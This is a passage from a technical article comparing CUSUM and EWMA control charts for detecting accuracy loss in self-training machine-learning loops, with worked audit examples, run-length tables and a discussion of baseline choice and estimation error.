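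Lorden proved in 1971 that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As the required ARL goes to infinity, the ratio of the CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest worst-case delay possible under that requirement approaches 1. This leaves open how much worse the CUSUM might be than the best rule at an ARL of 340.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that for any ARL a CUSUM threshold can achieve, no rule with an ARL at least as long has a smaller worst-case delay. The result holds at ordinary false-alarm rates as well as in the limit. Strictly, it applies to a slightly different recursion, in which the sum can go below zero for one audit before it restarts, but with a positive threshold both versions raise the alarm at the same time.

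The theorem has several conditions:

- The audits are independent of one another, given the onset.
- The error rate is constant before the onset and constant after it, so the decline is a single, permanent step.
- The designer knows both error rates exactly.

Self-training can violate all of these assumptions. The baseline may be uncertain or moving, and a decline may build up gradually. Both problems need separate treatment. The proof also shows only that a CUSUM is optimal for a required ARL, not that it is the best rule for a required chance of a false alarm within 20 rounds.

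Under Pollak's criterion, which averages over histories instead of taking the worst, the CUSUM is optimal only in the limit of rare false alarms. The competing Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest. Its delay stays within a constant of the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe versions with a carefully chosen starting value, for which this gap shrinks to zero.

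### When the loss is smaller than expected

The least realistic condition is that the size of the loss is known, because nobody can tell in advance whether a faulty filter will lower accuracy by one point or five.

Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 11%, but the chart is designed to detect a rise to 13%. An average audit then finds 11 errors, fewer than the break-even number of 11.44, so it lowers the sum by 0.13. The sum still tends to fall, though more slowly than it did at 10%, so an alarm requires a chance run of bad audits. Siegmund's approximation gives an average of about 52 audits before an alarm, compared with 8.3 for a rise to 13%.

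Much of this wait is unavoidable, because 100 labels give little evidence of a one-point loss. Even a chart designed for an error rate of 11% would need 39 audits to detect it. The next table compares three designs, each with its threshold adjusted to give an ARL of 338. All the figures come from Siegmund's approximation with the standard deviation held at three errors.

| True error rate | Designed for 13% | Designed for 11.5% | Designed for 11% |
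|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 52 audits | 40 audits | 39 audits |
| 11.5% | 27 audits | 23 audits | 24 audits |
| 13% | 8.3 audits | 9.4 audits | 10.6 audits |
| 16% | 3.2 audits | 4.2 audits | 5.0 audits |

The design for 11.5% is a good compromise. It takes one more audit than the original to detect a rise to 13% and 12 fewer to detect a rise to 11%. But 40 audits is longer than many self-training runs, so no choice of k makes a one-point loss easy to catch with audits of this size.

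Designing for too large a loss delays detection more when false alarms must be very rare. With an ARL of about 3,400, the chart designed for 13% takes around 150 audits to detect a rise to 11%, compared with 77 for the chart designed for 11%.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Many Steps into One*. As the ARL, A, increases, the delay grows in proportion to ln A if the sum drifts upward after the change, to (ln A)² if it has no drift, and to a power of A if it drifts downward. Under the normal approximation, the exponent of A is one third for the chart designed for 13% when the true error rate is 11%.

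Zhou and colleagues apply the theorem to language-model agents that store answers for reuse. A stored answer can become wrong when the underlying facts change, and some systems decide when to drop it using a counter that adds one for each failure and subtracts one for each success. They show that such a counter, if it cannot go below zero, is a CUSUM designed for an extreme change. For a stored answer that normally fails 5% of the time, equal weights are right only if it fails 95% of the time once outdated. If the failure rate rises only to 25%, the counter still tends to fall, because successes outnumber failures.

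Giving each failure the weight of seven successes fixes this. At a rate of one false alarm per roughly 160,000 uses, the reweighted chart detected the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than with equal weights. These run lengths come from exact calculations. In experiments with five language models answering questions over edited facts, vote counters modeled on two published systems, ExpeL and ACE, gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as the recommended method. That method also tests each memory before relying on it, so the weights account for only part of the difference.

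### Designing for an unknown loss

The simplest remedy is to design for the smallest loss that would matter. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the designer knows only a range of possible failure rates, then to a first approximation, tuning to the lower end of that range best protects against the worst case. The chart then responds slightly more slowly to large losses, as the table above shows. Designing for a loss too small to matter would slow that response for no benefit and raise alarms that nobody wants to act on.

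A team can also run several CUSUMs on the same audits, each designed for a different loss, and respond to the first alarm. More charts mean more chances of a false alarm, so each needs a higher threshold. For example, if one chart were designed for a rise to 11% and another for a rise to 13%, and their false-alarm rates added up, each would need an ARL of about 680 to keep the combined ARL near 340. The 13% chart would then take 9.7 audits to detect a rise to 13%, and the 11% chart would take about 50 to detect a rise to 11%. The pair would do somewhat better in practice, because the two charts often raise false alarms together and either can catch a real decline. But over such a narrow range of losses, the pair has no clear advantage over one chart designed for 11.5%. Several charts make more sense when the possible failures differ in kind or vary widely in size.

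The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) does not require choosing the size of accuracy loss to detect. For each possible onset, it finds the error rate that best fits the audits since then and computes the log-likelihood ratio for that rate. The statistic is the largest of these ratios. In the worked series, the eight audits from round 7 onward contain 106 errors in 800 outputs, or 13.25%. The log-likelihood ratio for that rate is 4.30, slightly above the CUSUM's 4.28.

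This flexibility also lets the GLR fit chance fluctuations more closely, so it needs a higher threshold for the same ARL. The GLR generally has no simple recursion, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes as a major drawback for streaming data, so researchers often limit the calculation to a window of recent observations. But a self-training run of 50 rounds is short enough for a computer to check every possible onset in an instant. The same review describes a mixture method, which averages the likelihood ratio over possible losses with weights chosen in advance. A team could give more weight to the losses it considers most likely.

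### Tests on machine-learning models

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) tests the CUSUM as a way to monitor medical AI. In the first simulation, the mean of a daily performance score falls from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With k = 0.6 and h = 4, the chart took 26.5 days on average to detect the fall and raised a false alarm about every 404 days.

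The fall is 0.6 standard deviations, so the usual reference value k would be half of that, 0.3. With k = 0.6, the sum has no drift after the change, and Siegmund's approximation gives a mean detection time of 5.166², or 26.7 days, very close to the simulation. Setting k to 0.3 and raising the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare would shorten the detection time to about 21 days. With k = 1, the sum drifts downward even after the change, so detection took 184 days, although false alarms became much rarer, at about one every 8,200 days.

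The second simulation used the measured performance of a small neural network on artificial data, scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a classifier separates two groups. The average scores before and after the change were again 0.86 and 0.83, and detection times were within about 10% of those predicted for normally distributed data. But at three of the four settings, false alarms came between 2.6 and 7.9 times as often as in the first simulation. A skewed distribution of daily scores could cause this, as it does in the binomial example, though Prathapan and colleagues do not identify the reason. A team that checks only whether detection times match the theory could therefore badly underestimate how often false alarms occur.

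Their third test more closely resembles a human audit. A model for detecting breast cancer read 100 mammography exams per simulated day, all from patients known not to have cancer. After 60 days, the researchers began applying a noise filter to the images. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears, rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a two-sided chart detected the change in 3.1 days on average, with a false alarm about every 285 days. Because specificity improved, this tested how well the chart detects change in general. The change was also about 1.6 standard deviations, larger than the loss in the running example.

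Franck and colleagues monitor calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a calibrated model gives many images a 70% chance of showing a vehicle, about 70% of those images show one. The score compares how probable each outcome is under the stated probabilities with how probable it is under a distorted version of them. The distortion can shift all the probabilities up or down, or make them more or less extreme.

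This chart's threshold changes over time. Before each new result, a computer simulates many histories of calibrated predictions that have not yet triggered an alarm and sets the threshold so that a fixed share of them will trigger one at the next step. This keeps the chance of a false alarm nearly constant from one step to the next, so the chance of one during a run of known length is easy to calculate. The method also works with samples of different sizes. In simulations with a false-alarm chance of 0.5% per step, the average run length was between 205 and 234 steps for calibrated predictions and between 14 and 43 for distorted ones. The results for distorted predictions reflect favorable conditions, because the chart was designed for exactly the distortion that occurred.

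In a less artificial test on real images, Franck and colleagues trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals but left out all images of planes and birds. After they corrected the network's probabilities, the chart raised no false alarms on 8,000 images of the familiar kinds. It then raised an alarm 47 images after planes and birds began to appear. This was an abrupt change in the input, whereas a self-training loop changes the model itself. Calibration can also worsen while accuracy stays the same, so the alarm alone would not show that the model was making more mistakes.

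In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the method within a single answer, where the change to detect is the first word fragment (token) of a false or unsupported statement. The test data contained 2,700 generated texts, 943 with at least one such statement. For each token, the detectors used 33 automatic measurements, including the probability the language model assigned to its own wording. Itkin set every detector to one false alarm per 100 tokens.

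A CUSUM based on normal distributions for the 33 measurements took about 41 tokens on average to raise an alarm. A simple linear classifier that judged each token separately took 30.8, and a CUSUM whose score came from a trained neural network took 11.5. These averages include only the onsets that each detector caught, and the neural network's CUSUM caught just 24%. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

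Itkin also measured where the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from. A better score for each token accounted for 12.9 tokens and accumulating evidence over time for 4.5, while the remaining 1.9 could be due to chance. A poor score could cancel the benefit of accumulation, as it did for the CUSUM based on normal distributions.

Human audits make the score easier to specify, because it comes from a count of errors that people have checked. If the outputs are a random sample, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the designer needs only two error rates instead of a model of 33 related measurements. However, audits provide less evidence. Itkin estimated that each token's measurements carry about 3.5 units of KL divergence, while a whole audit of 100 outputs in the running example carries 0.46.

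## The EWMA chart and how it compares

The CUSUM discards earlier audits all at once, when its sum returns to zero. The EWMA lets them fade. After each audit, it moves a fixed fraction of the way from its old value toward the new result:

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁.

Here xₙ is the number of errors in audit n, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest audit. The chart starts at the baseline, so z₀ = 10 in the running example, and it raises an alarm when zₙ exceeds a threshold. With λ = 1, the chart uses only the newest audit, which makes it a Shewhart chart.

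### Weights, noise and limits

Substituting the formula for zₙ₋₁, then for zₙ₋₂ and so on, shows how much each past audit counts:

zₙ = λxₙ + λ(1 − λ)xₙ₋₁ + λ(1 − λ)²xₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − λ)ⁿz₀.

With λ = 0.1, the newest audit has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%. The latest seven audits together have just over half the weight. The weights, including that of the starting value, add up to 1, so with 100 outputs per audit, zₙ can be read as an error rate in percent.

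If the audits are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of zₙ is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

λ²σ²[1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + … + (1 − λ)²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾].

The bracket is a geometric series with the sum [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ]/[1 − (1 − λ)²]. Its denominator equals λ(2 − λ), which gives

Var(zₙ) = σ² × λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ].

As n grows, the last factor approaches 1, and the standard deviation settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). In the example, σ is 3 points, so λ = 0.1 reduces the noise to 3 × √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.69 points. A lasting loss of three points is more than four standard deviations of the EWMA, but the EWMA rises gradually. After r bad audits, it has risen by 3(1 − 0.9ʳ) points on average, which is 0.3 after one audit and 1.7 after eight.

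The threshold is L standard deviations above the baseline. It can use the exact standard deviation, which starts small and grows toward a long-run value, or use the long-run value from the start. With L = 2.454, the time-varying threshold is 10.74 in round 1, and the first audit would need 18 errors to trigger an alarm. The long-run threshold is 11.69, which would require 27 errors. Montana State University's course notes, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, recommend the time-varying threshold because it greatly improves detection soon after the chart starts.

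### The same 14 audits

L = 2.454 comes from *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters* (Zwetsloot and Woodall, 2017), which uses it with λ = 0.1 for a two-sided chart with an ARL of 200. A two-sided chart also raises an alarm when the average falls too low. Each limit causes about half of the false alarms, so the upper limit alone gives an ARL of roughly 400, somewhat longer than the CUSUM's 338. The table applies the long-run upper limit, 11.69, to the audits from the CUSUM example.

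| Round | Errors in 100 | EWMA (threshold 11.69) | CUSUM (threshold 3.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.11 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 10.39 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 8 | 10.15 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.24 | 0 |
| 7 (onset) | 14 | 10.61 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 12 | 10.75 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 16 | 11.28 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.15 | 1.85 |
| 11 | 15 | 11.53 | 2.90 |
| 12 | 11 | 11.48 | 2.77 |
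| 13 | 13 | 11.63 | 3.23 |
| 14 | 15 | 11.97 (alarm) | 4.28 (alarm) |

Both charts raise the alarm in round 14, though the EWMA came very close in round 13. Giving the EWMA the same ARL as the CUSUM, 338, would mean lowering its threshold to about 11.64. The EWMA's value in round 13 was so close to this that the alarm could have come then.

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) includes a series of 19 simulated measurements whose mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth. On this series too, an EWMA with λ = 0.25 and a CUSUM perform alike, both signaling at the 16th measurement. A Shewhart chart with the same ARL as the EWMA never signals.

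### Choosing λ and the limit width

With a small λ, the chart averages over many audits, which helps it detect small losses, while a large λ lets it respond faster to big ones. To measure this tradeoff, Lucas and Saccucci divided the range between the control limits into narrow intervals and calculated the probability that the EWMA would move from each interval to every other at the next observation. They used these probabilities to calculate average run lengths (ARLs) for normally distributed data. The values below are for two-sided charts with long-run limits and an ARL of 500 when there is no shift. Each shift is measured in standard deviations of a single observation and is present from the start.

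| λ | L | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.615 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.814 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.962 | 41.8 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 3.054 | 71.2 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| 1 (Shewhart) | 3.090 | 201 | 54.6 | 7.3 |

L has to change with λ to keep false alarms equally rare. When λ is small, neighboring values of the EWMA are nearly the same, so the chart has fewer separate chances to cross its limit by accident, and a lower L is enough.

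Their design procedure starts with the acceptable ARL and the shift that matters most. The designer looks up the best λ and L for these in a table, then checks how the chart would handle other shifts. For an ARL of 500, the best λ is 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one and 0.36 to 0.37 for two. If more false alarms are acceptable, λ should be larger. At an ARL of 100, the best λ for a shift of one standard deviation is 0.16 to 0.18.

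The upper limit in the running example has about the same false-alarm rate as one side of a two-sided chart with an ARL between 100 and 300, which suggests a λ of about 0.15. A λ of 0.1 is only slightly worse at detecting a three-point loss and is better at detecting smaller ones.

A small λ also makes the threshold depend less on the assumption that the counts are normally distributed. The binomial counts in the example have a skewness of 0.27, but averaging with λ = 0.1 reduces this to about 0.08. The long upper tail should therefore cause fewer extra false alarms than it does on the CUSUM.

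### Three charts at equal false-alarm rates

The next table compares the charts, with thresholds set so that all charts in a group have the same ARL. The two-sided EWMA and CUSUM figures come from Lucas and Saccucci. The one-sided EWMA figures are simulation results from *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a software package for designing control charts. The Shewhart figures follow from the normal distribution, and the one-sided CUSUM figures from Siegmund's approximation.

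| Chart | ARL without a decline | Loss of 0.5 SD | Loss of 1 SD | Loss of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, two-sided | 465 | 189 | 52 | 7.0 |
| CUSUM, two-sided (k = 0.5, h = 5) | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| EWMA, two-sided (λ = 0.133, long-run limits) | 465 | 33.3 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Shewhart, one-sided | 500 | 115 | 33 | 5.3 |
| CUSUM, one-sided (k = 0.5, h = 4.38) | 500 | 31 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
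| EWMA, one-sided (λ = 0.1, time-varying limits) | 500 | 21.6 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

For a loss of one standard deviation, the detection times of the two-sided EWMA and CUSUM charts differ by less than half an audit, and both charts are about five times as fast as the two-sided Shewhart chart. The EWMA is faster than the CUSUM for a loss of half a standard deviation, partly because the CUSUM's reference value suits a loss of one standard deviation.

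The one-sided EWMA's figures assume that the decline begins at the first audit, when the time-varying threshold is lowest, which makes it look much better than the CUSUM. With long-run limits, interpolating in Lucas and Saccucci's tables gives about nine audits to detect a loss of one standard deviation, almost the same as the CUSUM. A 1999 comparison by Steiner, reprinted in Knoth's manual, isolates the effect of time-varying limits. For a two-sided chart with λ = 0.05 and L = 3, they shortened the wait for a signal after a shift from 13.5 to 9.0 observations, while the ARL without a shift fell only from 1,379 to 1,353. The advantage fades as the run goes on, and by round 10 of the running example, the time-varying threshold has covered 94% of the distance from the baseline to its long-run value.

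A head start also speeds up early detection. It places the starting value partway between the baseline and the threshold, so it takes less evidence to trigger an alarm if the model is already worse. In a two-sided version with λ = 0.1, starting halfway cut the average wait for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.3 observations to 6.9, but it also lowered the ARL without a shift from 500 to 468. A head start would suit a loop restarted after a repair that may not have worked.

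*Optimized control charts using indifference regions* (2023) made a broader comparison, tuning two-sided charts to different shifts at equal false-alarm rates and using long-run limits for the EWMA. The EWMA detected shifts of half a standard deviation faster, and the CUSUM was usually slightly faster for larger shifts. These differences are small and give little reason to prefer either chart for a run of 20 or 50 rounds.

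### How good audits can delay the alarm

The charts differ more after a run of unusually good audits. The CUSUM stops at zero, but the EWMA can fall well below the baseline and then has further to rise before it signals a loss. Statisticians call this inertia, and Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024) describe it as a major concern in control charting.

Suppose the audits in rounds 3 to 6 of the example had found 7, 6, 8 and 7 errors instead of 10, 13, 8 and 11. The EWMA would be at 9.05 when the decline began, instead of 10.24. With the same counts from round 7 onward, it would reach only 11.46 in round 14 and stay below its threshold. If the next two audits each found 13 errors, the alarm would come in round 16, two rounds late. The CUSUM would be at zero after round 6 with either set of counts, so it would still raise its alarm in round 14.

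Lucas and Saccucci calculated the worst-case detection delay for a two-sided EWMA. If the EWMA is at its lower limit when the mean rises by one standard deviation, detection takes 13.3 observations, compared with 10.1 from the usual starting point. The matching CUSUM takes 10.4 from its own worst starting point, zero. Lucas and Saccucci consider the EWMA's worst-case start highly unlikely. But a one-sided EWMA has no lower limit to stop its fall, so a long enough series of good audits could pull it below that point.

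Their remedy is a combined Shewhart–EWMA chart, which also raises an alarm if any single observation is far from the baseline. For an EWMA with an ARL of 500, they suggest setting these extra limits 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations from the baseline to keep added false alarms rare. In the running example, the limit at four standard deviations corresponds to 22 errors. By an exact binomial calculation, about one healthy audit in 3,200 would have at least 22 errors. This is ten times the rate that a normal approximation gives, but still low compared with the EWMA's own false alarm rate.

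The extra Shewhart limit helps detect a sudden collapse in accuracy. With the EWMA at 9.05, a single audit could find 35 errors in 100 without pushing the average over its threshold, but the Shewhart limit would catch this immediately. The limit doesn't help detect the three-point loss in the delayed example, because no audit there finds more than 16 errors.

A floor under the EWMA would also help with small losses. The one-sided charts in Knoth's package include one, called a reflection border. With a floor at the baseline of 10, the delayed example would again raise its alarm in round 14 at the same threshold. The floor makes false alarms somewhat more frequent, so a real design would need a slightly higher threshold. The chart would also no longer show the average error rate after good audits.

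### A readable average or a worst-case guarantee

The main practical argument for the EWMA is that its value is easy to understand. A CUSUM of 2.90 is hard to interpret for someone who doesn't know the chart, while an EWMA of 11.53 means that recent audits found errors in about 11.5% of outputs. Montana State University describes the EWMA as a forecast of the process mean at the next sample, updated with every observation.

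After a recent decline, however, the forecast is too optimistic. At the alarm in round 14, the EWMA estimate of the error rate is 12.0%, although the true rate has been 13% for eight rounds. Averaging the audits from the CUSUM's estimated onset in round 7 gives 13.25%, which is closer in this case.

Neighboring EWMA values share most of their data, so several increases in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. The rules engineers use to spot suspicious runs of points on a Shewhart chart therefore don't work on an EWMA chart.

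The argument for the CUSUM rests on Moustakides's theorem about worst-case delay. As the inertia example shows, this guarantee matters most when nobody can rule out a lucky series of audits just before the accuracy loss begins.

Zwetsloot and Woodall found another difference between the charts when the baseline is estimated. They simulated 50,000 baseline data sets, each with 50 or 100 samples of one or five measurements, and set up all three charts from each. With a known baseline, every chart would have had an ARL of 200. With estimated baselines, the ARL varied most for the Shewhart chart and least for the EWMA, with the CUSUM in between. The difference in variation between the CUSUM and the EWMA was largest when the samples contained only one measurement, and part of it arose because the CUSUM's ARLs were longer on average.

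This advantage may be smaller for audits. The simulated charts estimated the mean and the standard deviation separately, and errors in the estimated standard deviation accounted for nearly all of the Shewhart chart's variation. In a binomial audit, the standard deviation follows from the error rate. Errors in the estimated mean remain, and they affect the CUSUM and the EWMA more than the Shewhart chart because the first two add up small differences from the baseline.

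For a loop with a fixed, well-measured baseline, the CUSUM is the safer choice for raising alarms. A team can still plot the EWMA next to it to show roughly where accuracy stands. If the EWMA has no threshold of its own, it adds no false alarms.

### EWMA tests on classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have used the EWMA to detect concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answers. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) describes a chart for monitoring classifiers that learn from a stream of examples. Each prediction scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The chart raises an alarm when the EWMA of these scores rises too far above the average of all scores so far, which serves as an estimate of the unknown baseline. The method assumes that the true label of every example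 arrives immediately.

The main experiment used two artificial data sets whose correct labels suddenly reversed after 50 or 200 examples, and each stream ended after twice that number. After an alarm, the classifier discarded its old data and started learning again. Over 10,000 simulated streams of the SINE data set, with the reversal after 200 examples, a linear classifier averaged 52% accuracy without a detector and 90% with the EWMA. Two competing detectors reached 90% and 91%. Changing λ from 0.1 to 0.3 made almost no difference.

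On 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, the EWMA raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 70% to 86%, and the competing detectors did equally well at their best settings. Nobody knew whether or when the relationship in these data changed.

These results support using the EWMA to trigger retraining after large changes, but they provide little evidence about small accuracy losses, because a complete reversal of the labels is far easier to detect than a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13%. Ross and colleagues also measured the accuracy of classifiers that restarted after each alarm, which reflects detection delay only indirectly. When the labels changed gradually over 100 examples, a competing detector reached 87% accuracy with a nearest-neighbor classifier on SINE, compared with 82% for the EWMA.

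Their running baseline would suit a short self-training run poorly, because it absorbs the decline the chart is supposed to detect. In the 14 audits above, the average of all counts is 12.07 by round 14, above the EWMA of 11.97, so there would be no alarm. Anyone reusing the method should also recalculate its limits. The published formulas give L = 3.36 for an ARL of 400 at a 10% error rate but only 1.91 for an ARL of 1,000, which cannot be right because rarer false alarms require a wider limit.

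*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) addresses how to set the control limits. The chart tracks score vectors, which show how a small change in each model parameter would alter the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. These vectors average zero over the training data. If the relationship between inputs and answers changes, their average usually moves away from zero, even when accuracy stays the same. A multivariate EWMA averages the vectors, and the chart raises an alarm when the result is too far from its normal value.

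An earlier version of the method fitted the model to half the data and used the other half to set one constant limit. Wu and Apley instead use the bootstrap, which imitates new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing sample. They refit the model to each resampled data set, then simulate future observations from the examples left out of it. They also correct for the small number of left-out examples, which would otherwise make the limits too wide. This gives each time step its own limit, which accounts for uncertainty in both the fitted model and the future data.

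The first test of the limits used a linear model fitted to 2,000 examples, with a target false-alarm probability of 0.001 at each step. Across 50 repetitions without any change, the new limits kept the false-alarm rate close to this target, while the earlier method's rate was more than 60 times the target. In a typical run with a change at observation 201, the alarm came at observation 258. In a second test, a small neural network predicted the energy of a simulated mechanical system. Across 8,000 repetitions, the new limits kept the false-alarm rate at or below about 0.001, while the earlier method's rate was nearly 100 times the target when measurement noise was low.

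Both experiments monitor a fixed model while the data change. In a self-training loop, the model's parameters change every round, so score vectors from different checkpoints would not be directly comparable. The method for setting limits can be adapted more easily. A team could simulate many healthy runs, including the error in its estimated baseline, and use the results to choose a threshold for each round.

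## What counts as no decline when the model is meant to improve

Both charts compare new audits with a baseline, which has so far been a constant 10% error rate. Factories can use a constant because their machines should make the same part all year. A self-training loop is meant to improve the model, so the error rate should fall for some time, and nobody knows beforehand how far.

Suppose a loop starts at 85% accuracy, gains one point per round until it reaches 90% in round 6, stays there for several rounds, and then slips to 87%. The error rate falls from 15% to 10%, then rises to 13%. The slip is the same three-point loss as before, and people still audit 100 fresh outputs per round. Whether a chart can detect it depends on the baseline.

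### Four baselines on one loop

| Baseline | Its error rate | How the slip to 13% looks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15% | Two points better |
| Fixed floor of 88% accuracy | 12% | One point worse |
| Best earlier round | 10% | Three points worse |
| Previous round | 10% at first, then 13% | Three points worse once, then no change |

A team can audit the starting model thoroughly before the run, but comparing later rounds with it only shows whether the loop has undone all of its gains. A model that has lost only some of them still scores above the starting model, so the decline looks like an improvement.

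A fixed floor is the lowest accuracy that users would accept. With a floor of 88%, the chart can't start until round 4, when the model first reaches that accuracy. The later slip raises the error rate to only one percentage point above the permitted 12%. A CUSUM designed for an excess of that size, with an ARL of 338 at the floor, would take about 43 audits to detect it. With a floor of 85%, the chart would miss the slip because accuracy stays above the floor.

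Comparing the model with its best earlier round shows the full loss, which the CUSUM detects in about eight audits if that round's 10% error rate is accurate. But the round with the fewest errors owes its low count partly to luck. In five 100-item audits of a model with a steady 10% error rate, the lowest count averages between six and seven errors, so an unchanged model would seem to have lost more than three points of accuracy. A team can avoid this by auditing the chosen checkpoint again and using only the new count.

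In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) lets the user compare a model's current quality with its initial quality, a fixed target or its average over a first period. His method flags only deviations larger than a chosen tolerance, because with enough data a test can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which would not justify retraining. It also flags improvements larger than the tolerance, which he argues should be investigated if unexplained. A self-training loop would need a one-sided version that flags only declines.

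### Why slow loss escapes a comparison with the previous round

If the three points disappear gradually, half a point per round over six rounds, each comparison between neighboring rounds has to detect a half-point change in noise of 4.2 points. Adding up the comparisons doesn't help, because the sum of the round-to-round changes is just the last count minus the first, and the audits in between cancel out. If the sum restarts at zero whenever it turns negative, it always equals the latest count minus the lowest count so far. The chart then has no more evidence than two single audits, one of which was selected for a low count that is partly due to luck.

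Larger audits don't solve the problem if the rule allows small losses. If a rule rejects a checkpoint only when it is more than one point worse than the previous one, a model can lose half a point every round without being rejected, which adds up to ten points over 20 rounds.

Medical statisticians call this accumulation of small losses bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials that show only that a new drug is not much worse than the current one, which may have passed the same kind of trial. In simulations of medical software updates, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without a guaranteed error rate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that procedures that control errors over a series of tests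 can prevent it, but only if the data distribution stays the same.

### The cost of an uncertain baseline

We can only estimate the true error rate of the best earlier checkpoint. With 900 labels, the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so it is often off by about that much. The next table shows how this affects the CUSUM from the running example (k = 0.5, h = 4) when the true rate is 10%. The figures come from Siegmund's approximation, with the standard deviation held at three errors.

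| Estimated baseline | ARL without a decline | False alarm within 20 rounds | Audits to detect a rise to 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 52 | 32% | 5.5 |
| 10% (correct) | 338 | 6% | 8.3 |
| 11% | 3,900 | 0.5% | 16.2 |

A baseline that is one point too low makes false alarms more than six times as frequent. If the estimate is equally likely to be one point too low or too high, the ARL averages almost 2,000 audits, six times the intended value, but the average chance of a false alarm within 20 rounds still rises from 6% to 16%. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore distinguishes a chart's average performance over all possible baseline samples from its performance with one particular sample, which is what a team will experience because it has only one.

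Even large samples leave the ARL uncertain. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) reports that estimating a CUSUM's mean from 1,000 past observations still affects the ARL substantially. Errors in an estimated variance can distort the ARL more, though binomial audits mostly avoid them. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example by Hawkins and Olwell in which a variance error changed the true ARL by a factor of about 100.

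One remedy is to require that the ARL reach its target for, say, 90% of possible baseline samples, which means raising the estimated baseline by 1.28 standard errors. With 900 baseline labels and an estimate of 10%, the chart would use a baseline of 11.28%. Detecting a rise to 13% would then take 21 audits instead of eight. With 3,600 labels, detection would take 12 audits.

*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) measured the effect for short production runs. With a baseline of 25 small samples, the truncated ARL was between about 24 and 31, against a target of 30, and the paper recommends at least 100 samples where the target must hold. A shortfall within this range can greatly increase false alarms. If a run has 30 inspections, as the upper end of 31 suggests, a truncated ARL of 30 corresponds to a 6% chance of a false alarm during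 the run, and one of 24 to about 42%.

### Charts that learn the baseline during the run

A self-starting chart needs no separate baseline sample. It compares each audit with the average of all earlier audits, then includes the new one in that average. The average is noisy too, so the chart divides the difference for audit n by σ√(n/(n − 1)) instead of σ.

This average absorbs the decline, as in the EWMA chart of Ross and colleagues. After six healthy audits at 10%, the first bad audit at 13% is on average three points above the running average, but the seventh is only 1.5 points above it. With a reference value of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM's expected evidence peaks at about 1.2 after six bad audits, far below the threshold of 4, and then falls as the average moves closer to 13%. If 30 healthy audits come first, the expected evidence reaches 4 after about 12 bad ones, but few self-training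 runs have that many healthy rounds.

An improving model makes this worse because its early rounds raise the average. In the example, the first six rounds average 12.5% errors, so the slip to 13% would begin only half a point above that. A self-starting chart should ignore audits from before the model levels off, so someone has to decide when that happened.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* describes a chart for right-or-wrong data that never estimates the starting rate. After each observation, it uses Fisher's exact test to compare the errors before and after every point at which the rate could have changed. The test treats the total number of errors as fixed. If the rate never changed, those errors are equally likely to fall in any positions, so the probability of each division between before and after can be found by counting, without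 knowing the rate. The chart raises an alarm when the strongest evidence for a change at any point, after some smoothing, crosses a threshold.

The thresholds come from simulations of a million sequences with a 50% error rate, so the chart raises fewer false alarms than intended at other rates. A chart designed for an ARL of 500 had an actual ARL of 529 to 589 at a 10% error rate, depending on the smoothing, and around 1,000 at 1%.

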